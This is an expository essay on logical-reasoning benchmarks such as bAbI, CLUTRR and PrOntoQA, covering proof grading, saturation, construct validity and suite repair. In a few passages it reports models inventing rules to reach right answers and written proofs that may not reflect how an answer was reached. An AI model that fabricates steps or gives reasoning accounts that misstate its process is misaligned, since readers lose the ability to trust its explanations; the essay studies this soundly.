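1. It parses each sentence the model wrote, using the same simple grammar that the generator uses to write the passage. "Sam is a grimpus" becomes grimpus(sam). A sentence that doesn't fit the grammar counts as an error.
2. It searches for a way to derive the resulting formula from the passage and the conclusions it has already accepted.
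3. It classifies the step by validity, directness and usefulness.

A step is strictly valid if it follows by *modus ponens*, the only deduction rule in the reference proofs. It is broadly valid if it needs another rule, which combines two general statements into a third. A direct (or "atomic") step applies a rule once, while other valid steps skip intermediate steps. A misleading step starts from the reference proof but leads away from it. The table lists grades for some conclusions that a model might write after "Sam is a grimpus".

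| Next conclusion | Grade |
|---|---|
| Sam is a sterpus | Strictly valid, direct and useful |
| Sam is not loud | Strictly valid and useful, but skips "Sam is a sterpus" |
| Sam is shy | Strictly valid and direct, but misleading |
| Every lempus is a sterpus | Broadly valid |
| Sam is a dumpus | Invalid |

A proof counts as correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps leads to the right conclusion, even if the model also wrote invalid steps. Saparov and He used four measures that differ in which steps they accept. The strictest accepts only steps like the one in the first row. Another also accepts skipped steps, a third also accepts broadly valid steps, and the loosest accepts both.

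### Good steps and bad plans

Saparov and He tested versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT in 2022, and only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. It handled one-hop and three-hop items well. On five-hop items with invented categories and the statements in reverse order, it reached the right conclusion only 54.5% of the time by the loosest measure, which is about chance. It did about as well or slightly worse on the "false" version. It did much better on the "true" version, with no drop from three hops to five, apparently because it could use knowledge about real animals to skip steps.

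Its individual steps were mostly sound. In the five-hop experiments with invented categories, 93.2% of steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. (These published figures add up to 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly off.)

The model went wrong when it had several valid steps to choose from. For example, when asked whether Alex the zumpus is hot, it correctly deduced that Alex is a dumpus, and then needed only the rule that no dumpus is hot. Instead it used the rule that every dumpus is a vumpus, and went on to conclude that Alex is a numpus. By then it had made six valid deductions and had no rules left to apply. It then made up a rule that numpuses are jompuses, followed the categories back to zumpus, and wrongly answered "true".

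When larger models produced an incorrect proof, the first error was usually a misleading step of this kind. Smaller models were more likely to make an invalid step or skip a step as their first error. Models sometimes returned to the correct proof after a misleading step, but this became less likely the longer they had been away from it.

Saparov and He tried two remedies. Sampling 40 proofs per item and choosing the most probable gave 56%, and showing the model examples of a search that backs out of dead ends gave 55%. Each trial had only 100 items, so the margin of error is about 10 points and a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

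#### When the loosest measure is too loose

Saparov and He found that answer accuracy closely tracked the loosest measure of proof accuracy, and concluded that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning. If so, grading the steps may be unnecessary.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the published grading algorithm can fill in any number of skipped steps. It would therefore accept the dumpus proof, since it can derive "Sam is not loud" from "Sam is a grimpus" and disregard everything about dumpuses. The loosest measure mainly checks whether the model wrote the right final statement, which is nearly the same as checking the answer. This also explains why 54.5% is close to chance on a measure of whole proofs. Answer accuracy agreed well with both measures that allow skipped steps and poorly with both that don't, as we would expect if filling in steps caused the agreement.

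The strictest measure has the opposite fault of rejecting a sound proof that leaves out one obvious step. A better compromise might be to allow short skips but reject any proof that relies on an invented rule.

### Answers and proofs in later models

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) addresses the planning problem with RAP, a method in which a language model explores several possible next steps and returns to an earlier point when it reaches a dead end. On the "true" version of PrOntoQA with three to five hops, RAP got 94.2% of answers right but only 78.8% of proofs, so at least 15% of items had a right answer and a faulty proof. The proof score was still 14 points higher than with ordinary chain of thought.

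The advantage did not appear in every test. *LLM Reasoners* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used a program to grade the PrOntoQA proofs of Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023. The model scored 58% with an ordinary chain of thought, 59% with RAP, and 52% and 44% with two other search methods.

Models also make up rules on similar tests. *LAMBADA* (2022) reports a manual check of 50 five-step ProofWriter items that a model had answered correctly with a chain of thought. Only 28% of the proofs were correct. In 48% of the examples, the model had made up facts or rules, mostly ones that gave it a shortcut to the right answer. With 50 items, the 28% has a margin of error of about 12 points, but even 40% would be low given that every answer was right.

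Rewarding a model for correct answers during training could encourage such shortcuts, so *Flow of Reasoning* (2024) removed that reward for PrOntoQA and rewarded only steps that belong to the reference proof.

#### Models from 2023 to 2025

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, compared leading models from December 2023 and August 2024 on "false" PrOntoQA items with one to three hops. When they simply asked the question, the 2023 version of GPT-4 got 83% right, but its replies averaged 1.8 tokens, so there were usually no steps to grade. With its four best prompts, it scored between 94% and 99%. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B) scored between 91% and 98% when they were taught a proof strategy in the prompt.

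They concluded that reasoning had stalled over those nine months. But GPT-4 already scored so close to the maximum on this test that it had little room to improve, so saturation explains the result at least as well.

McGinness and Baumgartner also checked whether each reply contained all the steps of the reference proof. They used a general-purpose language parser, which accepts more varied wording than Saparov and He's grammar. In the 2024 models, sound reasoning correlated only weakly or moderately with right answers. The method may have weakened this correlation, because answers vary little when nearly all of them are right and because the check doesn't penalise a model for adding false steps to the required ones.

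By 2025, answer accuracy on five-hop items was also near the ceiling. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 500 of the hardest five-hop items. GPT-4o scored 94.4% to 100% and R1 96% to 100%, depending on the prompting method.

GPT-4.1-mini also judged individual steps by criteria adapted from Saparov and He. Every step was valid in only 7.6% of GPT-4o's solutions and 13.1% of R1's. These figures shouldn't be compared with the PrOntoQA scores, because the paper doesn't name the test they come from, and the solutions it prints are from FLD, a harder suite with more deduction rules, on which GPT-4o answered at most 58.3% of questions correctly. The judge's mistakes can't explain such low figures. It agreed with human checks on over 98% of steps, so it would wrongly fail at most about 18% of valid ten-step solutions.

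Fine-tuning made one model's solutions more likely to be valid at every step, but also more likely to include unneeded steps. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions in plain English, including 3,200 three-hop PrOntoQA items. Its score on five-hop PrOntoQA rose from 64.6% to 99.6%. In the separate step grading, the share of solutions with only valid steps rose from 4.5% to 40.9%, but the share in which every step served a later one fell from 17.4% to 8.5%.

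None of these studies reports grades for individual reasoning steps on PrOntoQA for a model released after August 2024. Current models probably write sound five-hop proofs most of the time, but their answer scores aren't enough to confirm this.

### Proofs on CLUTRR

CLUTRR items also come with proofs. In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to write these proofs. They trained the networks on 300,000 stories with two, four or six facts and tested them on stories with two to ten. A program checked that every step followed CLUTRR's kinship rules and used only facts from the story or an earlier step.

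The researchers compared different ways of ordering a proof. In one story, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Florence is Gregorio's sister. A forward proof first derives that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, then that Florence is her granddaughter. A backward proof starts with the conclusion about Florence and then justifies the claim about Gregorio.

Networks trained on forward proofs wrote valid proofs more often, but those trained on backward proofs generally gave more correct answers. Gontier and colleagues' explanation is that a backward proof states the answer in its first step, so the network can copy it even if the rest of the proof goes wrong. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether one checks answers or proofs.

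Networks that gave an answer with no proof often did better than either kind trained with proofs on stories written with simple templates. But when the researchers supplied a correct proof, the networks trained with proofs did better than those trained without on stories of up to six facts. The proofs that the networks wrote themselves were often too faulty to help, especially on the crowd workers' stories, where most were invalid. These networks had only about three million parameters, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

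### Whether the model used the steps it wrote

A model may write a valid proof but reach its answer another way. Gontier and colleagues raise this possibility: if networks can answer well without a proof, a network that writes one may be computing the answer separately, and the proof could give readers a false sense that they understand the network. A model can also reach an answer through a sound internal process but write a poor explanation of it. Models that reason in hidden states leave no written steps to grade.

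*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal activity of Llama 2 7B on short PrOntoQA items. In one item, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses, Max is a lempus, and the question is whether Max is bright. The researchers divided the written proof into ten small predictions. In each one, the model chooses which statement to write next, copies a statement from the passage, or draws a conclusion.

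They concentrated on the model's 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. To find out which heads mattered, they replaced the activity of selected heads with an average from other items. About 400 working heads were enough to keep over 90% of the model's original accuracy. The model did not use separate sets of heads for choosing, copying and concluding, and the heads that mattered most for concluding could handle all three.

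Next they traced where the model got each word of its proof. Several heads supplied the same word at once, all of them in the second half of the network. They drew on different places:

- When the model copied a statement, the word came mainly from the question and its passage.
- When it drew a conclusion, some heads took the word from the steps it had already written.
- Some heads took the word from the solved examples in the prompt, where the same invented category played a different role.

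The second finding is evidence that the model uses its written steps, at least in part. The third is more worrying, because a word taken from an unrelated example can be right only by coincidence, and a step grader could not distinguish a correct word copied this way from one the model inferred.

The tracing shows which words the heads attended to, but not how much each route mattered. Dutta and colleagues left all the routes running while they traced them, because a large model can compensate when one part is switched off. Testing whether the model needs its written steps would require blocking the routes from those steps and checking whether the conclusions change. The study also covers only one fairly small model, which followed a fixed format on very short proofs. It leaves out the network layers thought to store factual knowledge.

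Zhou and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict the final answer from the model's internal state after each written step of FLD proofs of 10 to 20 steps. By their measure, the classifier found the right answer about eight steps before the end for Llama 3.1 8B and nearly nine for Qwen 2.5 7B. According to the paper's appendix, they counted from the first correct prediction that follows a wrong one. With only two possible answers, a classifier that guessed at random would often make such a prediction early in the proof, so the result may not show that the models settle on an answer long before they finish the proof.

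## What a score says about reasoning outside the suite

A model may answer bAbI's questions by sound reasoning and still be unable to reason about much else. Someone who concludes from a score of 99% that the model "can reason" relies on three premises:

1. The model found its answers by reasoning, not by remembering them or using a shortcut.
2. The suite contains the kinds of reasoning that the conclusion is about.
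3. A model that reasons well about the suite's items can do the same with other material.

Tests for contamination, shortcuts and unsound steps only help determine whether the model reasoned at all. Whether its score indicates reasoning ability outside the suite also depends on what the items contain and how models perform on other tasks.

### What the suites contain and omit

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people use it to measure. It therefore depends on what people claim a score shows, as well as on the test. bAbI's task 7 may be a good test of counting objects in very short stories but is a poor test of mathematical reasoning. To assess a claim about reasoning in general, we can ask how much the suites require each of four things that most real problems involve.

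| | bAbI | CLUTRR | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Either the classroom or the playground", with the answer "maybe" | None intended, since fixed conventions settle doubtful cases | None |
| Background knowledge | Little, and the training questions should supply it | Kinship rules that the story doesn't state | None in the version with invented words |
| Search among many options | Short routes between rooms, in one task | One chain of relatives | One line of categories with a few dead ends |
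| Deciding what is relevant | Many irrelevant sentences, all of a few familiar types | Optional extra facts about relatives | Extra rules about similar categories |

bAbI's designers were open about these gaps. Weston and colleagues noted that their sentences are short and contain little nesting, and they left deeper forms of deduction and induction to later tasks. They also described the data as noiseless. A reader of bAbI never has to decide which of two witnesses to believe, or notice that a document leaves out the one fact that matters. Someone who works out from a set of emails who approved a payment has to do both.

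Because of these omissions, a high score supports only a conclusion like "the model can follow a short chain of explicit facts", which is a real ability but a small part of reasoning. The suites can still be good tests of what they contain.

### Is passing a prerequisite?

If bAbI's tasks are prerequisites for full text understanding, as Weston and colleagues claimed, a failure means much more than a pass.

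Failing bAbI can be much stronger evidence about a model's general reasoning than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the models being considered reason well in general, and that all of these pass bAbI. If 80% of the other models also pass, a pass raises the probability that a model reasons well from 30% to only 35%, while a failure lowers it to zero. As a suite becomes saturated, nearly all the weaker models pass, so a pass gives almost no evidence that a model reasons well.

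Weston and colleagues hoped that success or failure on any bAbI task would "unequivocally provide feedback" on a system's capabilities. A failure is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability only if capable models rarely fail. If 20% of capable models fail because of the format, and 20% of the others fail too, a failure leaves the probability that the model is capable unchanged at 30%.

A model can fail by being too careful. Asked for the colour of Greg the swan, a model that knows about black swans might reasonably reply that nobody can tell. A model might pick up bAbI's and CLUTRR's conventions from a few solved examples, but without any it has to guess them.

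Models can also fail because of wording or the form of the answer. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) wrote two versions of each of 500 problems about family relationships. One version uses ordinary words, as in "Ben is a parent of Eric. Julia and Ben are siblings." The other defines invented terms, such as "nuk(x,y) means x is a parent of y", and then states the same facts with them. Both ask how Julia is related to Eric, and the correct answer is "aunt". Four models answered both immediately and after up to 512 tokens of reasoning.

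| Model | Immediate answer: ordinary words | Immediate: invented terms | With reasoning: ordinary words | With reasoning: invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Qwen3.8-27B solves about 85% of these family-relationship problems when it can reason briefly before answering. A tester who demanded immediate answers in invented terms to the same problems would conclude that it can't work out family relationships.

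Pashby accepted only 15 answers, and some of Qwen3.8-27B's failures were replies outside that list. The model gave such replies to 106 of the problems in ordinary words and 247 of those in invented terms. Many were kinship words, such as "grandchild" where the list has separate words for boys and girls. The other three models nearly always answered from the list, so unlisted replies can't explain their gaps.

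In a follow-up with extra, unrelated relatives in each problem, Pashby listed the permitted answers in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B's score on invented terms rose from 56.4% to 91.6%, without any separate reasoning. The list may have helped with the reasoning as well as the format, because it showed the model familiar kinship words. Either way, the model could combine the relationships, but the original prompt did not elicit this ability.

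So the prerequisite claim holds, and a failure is informative, only if the model knew the conventions, could answer in the required form and had room to work. An assessor can check this by reading a sample of the wrong answers, listing the allowed answers and repeating the test with a larger output limit. If the model still fails, the case that it lacks the skill is much stronger.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

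A test that measures a widely useful ability should usually favour the same models as other tests of that ability. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, studied this with 32 question-answering benchmarks and 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020. An approach is a network design together with a way of training it. They call the agreement between two benchmarks concurrence, and calculate it in three steps:

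1. Train each approach on the first benchmark's training data and test it on that benchmark's test data.
2. Do the same with the second benchmark, starting again from the untrained approach.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of 20 scores.

They use two kinds of correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's coefficient considers only the order of the scores:

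τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Twenty approaches make 190 pairs. If 171 pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks and 19 are reversed, τ is 0.8, which Liu and colleagues use as the rough threshold for high concurrence.

The main point of comparison is SQuAD, which consists of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. SQuAD's Kendall coefficients with five other human-written benchmarks ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, but its coefficient with bAbI fell below that range. Tamari and colleagues later added their recombined questions from Dyna-bAbI to the comparison.

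| Compared with SQuAD | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Original bAbI tasks, one at a time | −0.40 to 0.08 | −0.35 to 0.03 |
| Questions mixing two tasks | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Questions mixing seven tasks | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The low correlations for the original bAbI mainly reflect saturation, because a test can't rank approaches when nearly all of them get full marks. They don't establish that bAbI measures something unrelated to reading, or that recombining its tasks fixed this. On task 2, 16 of the 20 approaches scored exactly 100%, so the correlation depends on the other four. Leaving out one of those four, BiDAF++, which scored 80.7%, changes the correlation from slightly positive to about −0.3.

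Much of the 0.92 correlation comes from one large difference between two groups of approaches. The figure covers 19 approaches, because one has no score on the mixed questions. The ten that had already learned from ordinary text scored 81% to 89% on SQuAD and 48% to 80% on the mixed questions, while the nine that had not scored 65% to 73% and 31% to 44%. Two groups this far apart produce a high correlation almost by themselves. Within the first group, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.75, and within the second about 0.48. The mixed questions are still clearly better than the original tasks at identifying good approaches.

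Concurrence isn't evidence that a test requires reasoning, either. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark whose passages are 150 random words. Each question is a garbled copy of the words around a missing word, which the model has to find. The benchmark had high concurrence with SQuAD for approaches without pretraining, presumably because matching similar words helps on both. SQuAD is a reading test on which such matching often works, so low concurrence with it would not show that a test of pure logic is flawed.

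The calculation also compares approaches rather than trained models. Each approach is trained separately on each benchmark, and Liu and colleagues stress that a model trained only on SQuAD does poorly on other tests. High concurrence could help a researcher in 2021 choose a network design, but it doesn't show whether a current language model that scores 95% on the mixed questions will understand a police report.

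### One chain of relatives

CLUTRR's stories can have ten facts, but every rule joins two relationships into a third, so a solver only ever has to find a chain of relatives between the two people in the question and keep combining pairs of links until one remains. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, point out that the most successful networks on CLUTRR have this procedure built in. A near-perfect score from such a network therefore depends partly on what its designers knew about the test.

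Their own benchmark, NoRA, has problems that don't fit the procedure. In one example, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome, and goes to school with Eve. The question is how Mary is connected to Rome. In NoRA's world, schoolmates are underage, and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The chain from Mary to Rome goes through John and doesn't include Eve. But without the fact about Eve, a solver couldn't tell that John is underage, and he might be an adult who has moved away.

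Das and colleagues count the facts in a proof that are not on any chain connecting the two entities in the question. They trained several networks on problems with at most two such facts and tested them on problems with three or more. An Edge Transformer, a network designed for reasoning about relationships, scored 88.5% on new problems like those it was trained on and 6.0% on the harder ones.

Das and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3 the complete list of rules and two solved examples. It was nearly perfect when no off-chain facts were needed. When three were needed, it solved none of the problems that took seven steps. It did slightly better on some longer problems, but the researchers found that these allowed shortcuts. These results are from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

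NoRA was designed to close CLUTRR's loopholes, but it introduced new ones. Some of its stories include ambiguous facts, such as that Eve is the child of either Ann or Paul. On one of the difficult test sets, a version of the Edge Transformer scored 78.5% on problems with ambiguity and only 5.6% on those without it, although ambiguity should make the problems harder. Das and colleagues traced this to shortcuts in most of the ambiguous problems. Because a model can succeed by using these shortcuts, failures on NoRA are more informative than successes.

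#### Combining several chains

In other problems, a single chain narrows down the answer but doesn't settle it. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) introduced STaR, a benchmark of such problems about regions in space and intervals in time. If region A touches B from the outside and B partly overlaps C, five of the eight possible relationships between A and C remain. Another chain from A to C rules out some of these, and a solver has to combine the chains until one relationship is left.

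*Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) tested language models on STaR with the full table of rules in the prompt, so the models only had to apply them. The figures are for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on chains of nine links.

| Chains to combine | Space | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 78% |
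| Two | 48% | 44% |
| Three | 30% | 30% |

Guessing would solve 12.5% of the space problems and about 8% of the time problems. Each setting had only about 50 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The decline is still too large to be due to chance.

The prompts used numbers in place of relationship names, which made them awkward to read, but this can't be the main cause of the decline because o3-mini scored 90% on single chains in the same format. The extra steps don't fully explain it either. If the model got each chain right 90% of the time and combined them without error, it would score about 81% with two chains and 73% with three. Khalid and colleagues read the reasoning of two small open models and found that they overlooked a larger share of the chains as more were added. OpenAI hides o3-mini's full reasoning, but the summaries suggested the same problem.

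Language models trained on STaR failed differently. Some items contain a chain in which all the links but one mean "is the same region as", so the remaining link is the answer. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit such chains. Its average score on problems with two nine-link chains did not show how much its accuracy depended on the answer. It got every item right when the two regions were the same or the second lay deep inside the first, but none when the first lay deep inside the second.

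A high CLUTRR score is weak evidence about problems that need facts from outside the chain or several chains at once. Specialised networks do nearly perfectly on STaR, even though they have to learn the table from examples, so the problems are solvable and o3-mini's score of 30% reflects a real limit of the model under these conditions.

### Does practice on generated logic carry over?

A high score after training on generated logic problems would mean more if such training improved reasoning in general, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Training on Reasoning Gym and Reasoning Core raised small models' scores on other tests by 9 or 10 points in some cases and by less than 2 in others. Training Qwen3-8B with checked proofs also improved its performance on FOLIO's human-written problems.

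By contrast, scores on Spiesberger and colleagues' control benchmarks stayed flat after training on murder mysteries and grid puzzles, although those controls were poor. Training on one task often helps on some other task, but nobody can yet use the score on the trained task to predict by how much.

A model trained only on generated problems can fail after even a small change in the generator. In *Project Auto-World* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write several programs that generate families under NoRA's rules. They trained an Edge Transformer separately on the output of each of five programs and tested it on all five. It scored between 92% and 99% on problems from the program it had trained on, but between 1% and 59% on problems from the others, although the rules were identical and no problem involved more than eight people or other entities.

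The network that scored 1% had scored 98% on problems from the program that generated its training data. It had learned something about the families that program tends to produce rather than the rules that hold in all families. BERT failed in much the same way when Zhang and colleagues changed how they sampled SimpleLogic problems.

More varied training helped considerably. *Auto-World* trained another network on a mixture from 13 sources and then on further rounds of hard problems. On test problems that an automated search had selected because other networks failed on them, it scored 86% to 87%, while networks trained only on problems found by such searches scored 50% to 68%. On a particularly hard set designed by a coding agent, it scored 57%, while the networks trained only on search-found problems scored 3% or 4%.

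These networks took graphs as input and learned only from the generated data, so the results don't carry over directly to language models. But they support testing any model on a generator it has not trained on, even when the rules are the same. They also suggest that a high score should count for less when a model was trained on one generator's output than when it was trained on the output of many.

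### Overstating and understating what models can do

An optimistic interpretation of high scores is that the models have learned to follow rules written in ordinary language. The title of a 2020 paper by Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, sums up the idea. (Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models.)

The best evidence for this comes from tests that state rules in a form the model is unlikely to have been trained on. Given a table of spatial rules in a numerical code, o3-mini solved 90% of nine-link chains, though some had an easy route to the answer. Gemma 4 31B solved 99.8% of Pashby's problems in invented terms when it had room to reason. It is hard to see how a model could do that without using the definitions, for example by remembering sentences about families.

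Critics can accept these results and still say that high scores mislead. Their strongest argument is that success on one set of problems often doesn't carry over to another set with the same rules. If the Edge Transformer had learned the rules of kinship, its performance wouldn't depend on which program chose the families. If o3 could apply any list of rules, it should have been able to use the fact about Eve.

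Both sides have good evidence, but much of it concerns different kinds of model. Small networks trained on one generator's output tend to learn patterns specific to that generator. Large language models that write out their reasoning can apply unfamiliar rules along a single chain quite reliably, but those of early 2025 did much worse when they had to combine several lines of evidence. A 99% score means something different for each kind of model, which is a good reason to distrust general claims about such scores.

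People can also read too much into failures. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned researchers against reporting failures in ways that understate what language models can do. This mistake is easy to make with these suites. BERT, which had trouble with SimpleLogic, is a model from 2018, and the planning errors on PrOntoQA date from 2022. Khalid and colleagues caution that their conclusions may quickly become obsolete as newer models appear. Citing any of these results as a fact about today's language models is at least as much of a stretch as citing 99% on bAbI as proof of general reasoning.

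A low CLUTRR score can be a very poor guide to whether language models can sustain a long argument, even months later. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level mathematics problems in June 2026. By November, AI had contributed to computer-checked proofs on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Earlier that year, GPT-5.4 had got only 60% of CLUTRR's longest stories right.

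The same proofs don't show that models are reliable on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group.

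Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that gets each question right 97% of the time, independently of the others, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The 85.8% also comes from questions that Kelly and colleagues selected because at least one leading model had failed on them, so it probably understates how consistent these models are on easy questions. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which bAbI, CLUTRR and PrOntoQA don't test. Extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text.

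Still, the result counts against the strict version of the prerequisite claim, which holds that advanced reasoning requires perfect performance on simple tasks. Models that make mistakes on simple questions do contribute to research mathematics. A mathematician who uses AI to look for a proof needs only one attempt to succeed, and a proof checker can reject the rest, whereas someone who asks a model a simple question usually gets one answer and has no checker.

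## Choosing a use, a repair or a replacement for an old suite

An evaluator can keep an old suite for a narrower purpose, repair it or replace it. Keeping it makes sense when a failure would still be informative, even if a pass would not. Repairing it makes sense when it tests the right skill but is too easy. It needs replacing when it never contained what the evaluator cares about, such as weighing conflicting evidence, because no generator setting will add that.

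### Keeping the suite for narrower work

bAbI's tasks are still useful for locating faults, because each needs little more than one skill. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) describes a system that joins Llama 3.3 70B to a program that learns logical rules and another that reasons with them. The researchers tested it on the bAbI tasks that their implementation could handle. The rule learner needed four variables instead of three on tasks that they modelled with explicit times, and testing one skill at a time makes such requirements easy to spot.

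Newer suites do this job for neural network designers without using any English. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) collected 16 small tasks, such as copying 128 symbols in reverse order or keeping a running total. Each task has 100,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples, and a design counts as solving a task if it reaches 90%. They compared 24 designs on these tasks, using small models to limit the computation needed.

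*Physics of Language Models* (2025) objects to tasks like copying and recall because small, shallow networks solve them easily, so they don't test the strength of a design. That is a good reason not to rank the best designs by these tasks, but they can still reveal faults, since a new network that can't copy a sequence has a problem worth fixing.

Evaluating very small language models also requires easy tests. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) has 19 tasks based on studies of children's reasoning, with 11 questions each. On transitive inference (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C), two small models scored 9% and 36%, or one and four correct answers out of 11. A generator like bAbI's could produce a thousand questions about a similar skill, which would make the comparison far more precise.

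The suites can also show how much different designs learn from limited training. Mohsenvand trained one version of the pair layer on CLUTRR chains of two or three facts. Its test scores ranged from 59.6% to 61.1% over three training runs, and an earlier system, DSR-LM, had scored 60.98% on the same data, so a single run could have put either system ahead. The ranking can also change with the amount of training data. *CORE* (2026) compares methods that learn from 5, 10 or 100 generated puzzles. The paper's own method did best on ZebraLogic with 5 or 10 examples, but another method did better with 100.

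In controlled studies, a researcher changes one part of the training and keeps the rest fixed. Spiegelhalter and colleagues used bAbI to study how a model can learn a new task without forgetting what it already knows. They tried 25 combinations of training length and the share of ordinary text in the training data. The bAbI score stopped improving after about 316 million tokens, and 5% to 10% of ordinary text was enough to preserve general knowledge. They warn that results on template-generated tasks may not hold for more complex ones.

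PrOntoQA has a similar role in research on hidden reasoning steps. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) found that hidden steps trained only on final answers worked no better than having none. They used maths word problems for their main experiments and PrOntoQA as a second, more controlled test. Saturation by strong models doesn't matter for this purpose, as long as the training methods under study still produce different scores.

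### What each repair prevents

| Repair | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Generate new items at every use | Recall of published answers | Practice on the same generator's output |
| Keep the settings and seed private | Copying of the exact test | Practice on many settings at once |
| Choose hard cases on purpose | High scores earned on easy items | Practice on hard cases of the same kind |
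| Raise the depth | A ceiling at the old depths | Failures caused by longer text, and practice at the new depths |
| Retire levels at the ceiling | Easy levels that hide differences in the average | A later model that fails at an easy level |

None of these repairs stops anyone from training on a public generator's output. Keeping the test settings private gives limited protection, because a developer could train on all of them. PrOntoQA's original experiments had 18 combinations, from three proof lengths, two sentence orders and three kinds of category. An evaluator gets more protection by adding something new, such as another deduction rule, and keeping that code private as well. Outsiders then can't check the result, so a reasonable compromise is to publish the code after the test and write a new variation for the next one. Akhtar and colleagues found that even private tests can saturate.

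*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) presents a system that writes new test documents about library subjects. The paper calls the usual defence of synthetic tests "weaker than it looks". Writing documents after a model's training ends ensures that the model hasn't seen those documents, but it may still have seen similar ones.

Retiring easy levels loses almost no information. Suppose two models both score 100% at one, three and five hops, but 60% and 80% at ten. Their averages are 90% and 95%, so averaging shrinks a 20-point difference to five. The evaluator can report the ten-hop score alone and keep a few dozen easy items to catch faults.

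#### Choosing hard cases

A generator that samples at random may produce mostly easy problems, even if its rules allow very hard ones. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2021) showed how to find the hard ones. In its problems, the solver gets a set of rules, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples", and has to decide whether any list of ingredients obeys them all.

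The difficulty depends on α = *m*/*n*, the number of rules divided by the number of ingredients. With 10 ingredients, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. If each rule is a random condition on three ingredients, it excludes one list in eight, so *m* rules leave an average of 1,024 × (7/8)^*m* lists.

| Rules | α | Average number of lists left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 71 |
| 50 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.02 |

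With 20 rules a problem almost always has a solution, and with 80 it almost never does, so a model can guess the answer from the length of the passage. Between those sizes, both answers are common and the solver may have to search. Richardson and Sabharwal took most of their problems from the range where 40% to 60% have a solution. This also weakens the rule-counting shortcut that BERT used on SimpleLogic.

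Researchers then built a harder version of RuleTaker. An automatic solver could settle the typical problem in the original version without trying out any assumptions. Networks trained on the original data did very well on the original problems but barely beat guessing on the harder ones.

| Model | Original RuleTaker | Hard RuleTaker |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 97.5% | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa | 98.7% | 59.6% |
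| Always giving the most common answer | 43.0% | 50.0% |

The drop reflects both the difficulty of the new problems and their unfamiliarity, because neither network had trained on problems of that kind. T5 could learn to solve hard problems when trained on them. After training on ingredient puzzles with 5 to 12 ingredients, it solved 93.4% of new ones. Its accuracy on puzzles with 50 ingredients fell to 59.1% for easy cases and 51.8% for hard ones. Hard sampling therefore exposed a gap that the ordinary test had missed, but a developer could close much of that gap with training data made the same way.

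The method also needs a suite whose rules can express problems that are hard even for a program. The original PrOntoQA's rules can't, because each has a single condition and a program can simply follow the links. An evaluator can still favour its harder items, such as those with long dead ends.

### Replacing the suite with BeyondBench

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a replacement that generates its problems when someone runs the test. It has 29 easy tasks involving arithmetic, counting and sorting, 5 medium tasks on number sequences, and 10 hard tasks, including Sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi, for a total of 44.

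Each generator takes a seed and settings such as the length of a list. For arithmetic, a program computes the answer directly. For puzzles like Sudoku, a solver lists every valid solution, and the grader accepts any of them. For example, it would accept either of the two ways to place four queens on a 4 × 4 chessboard so that none attacks another.

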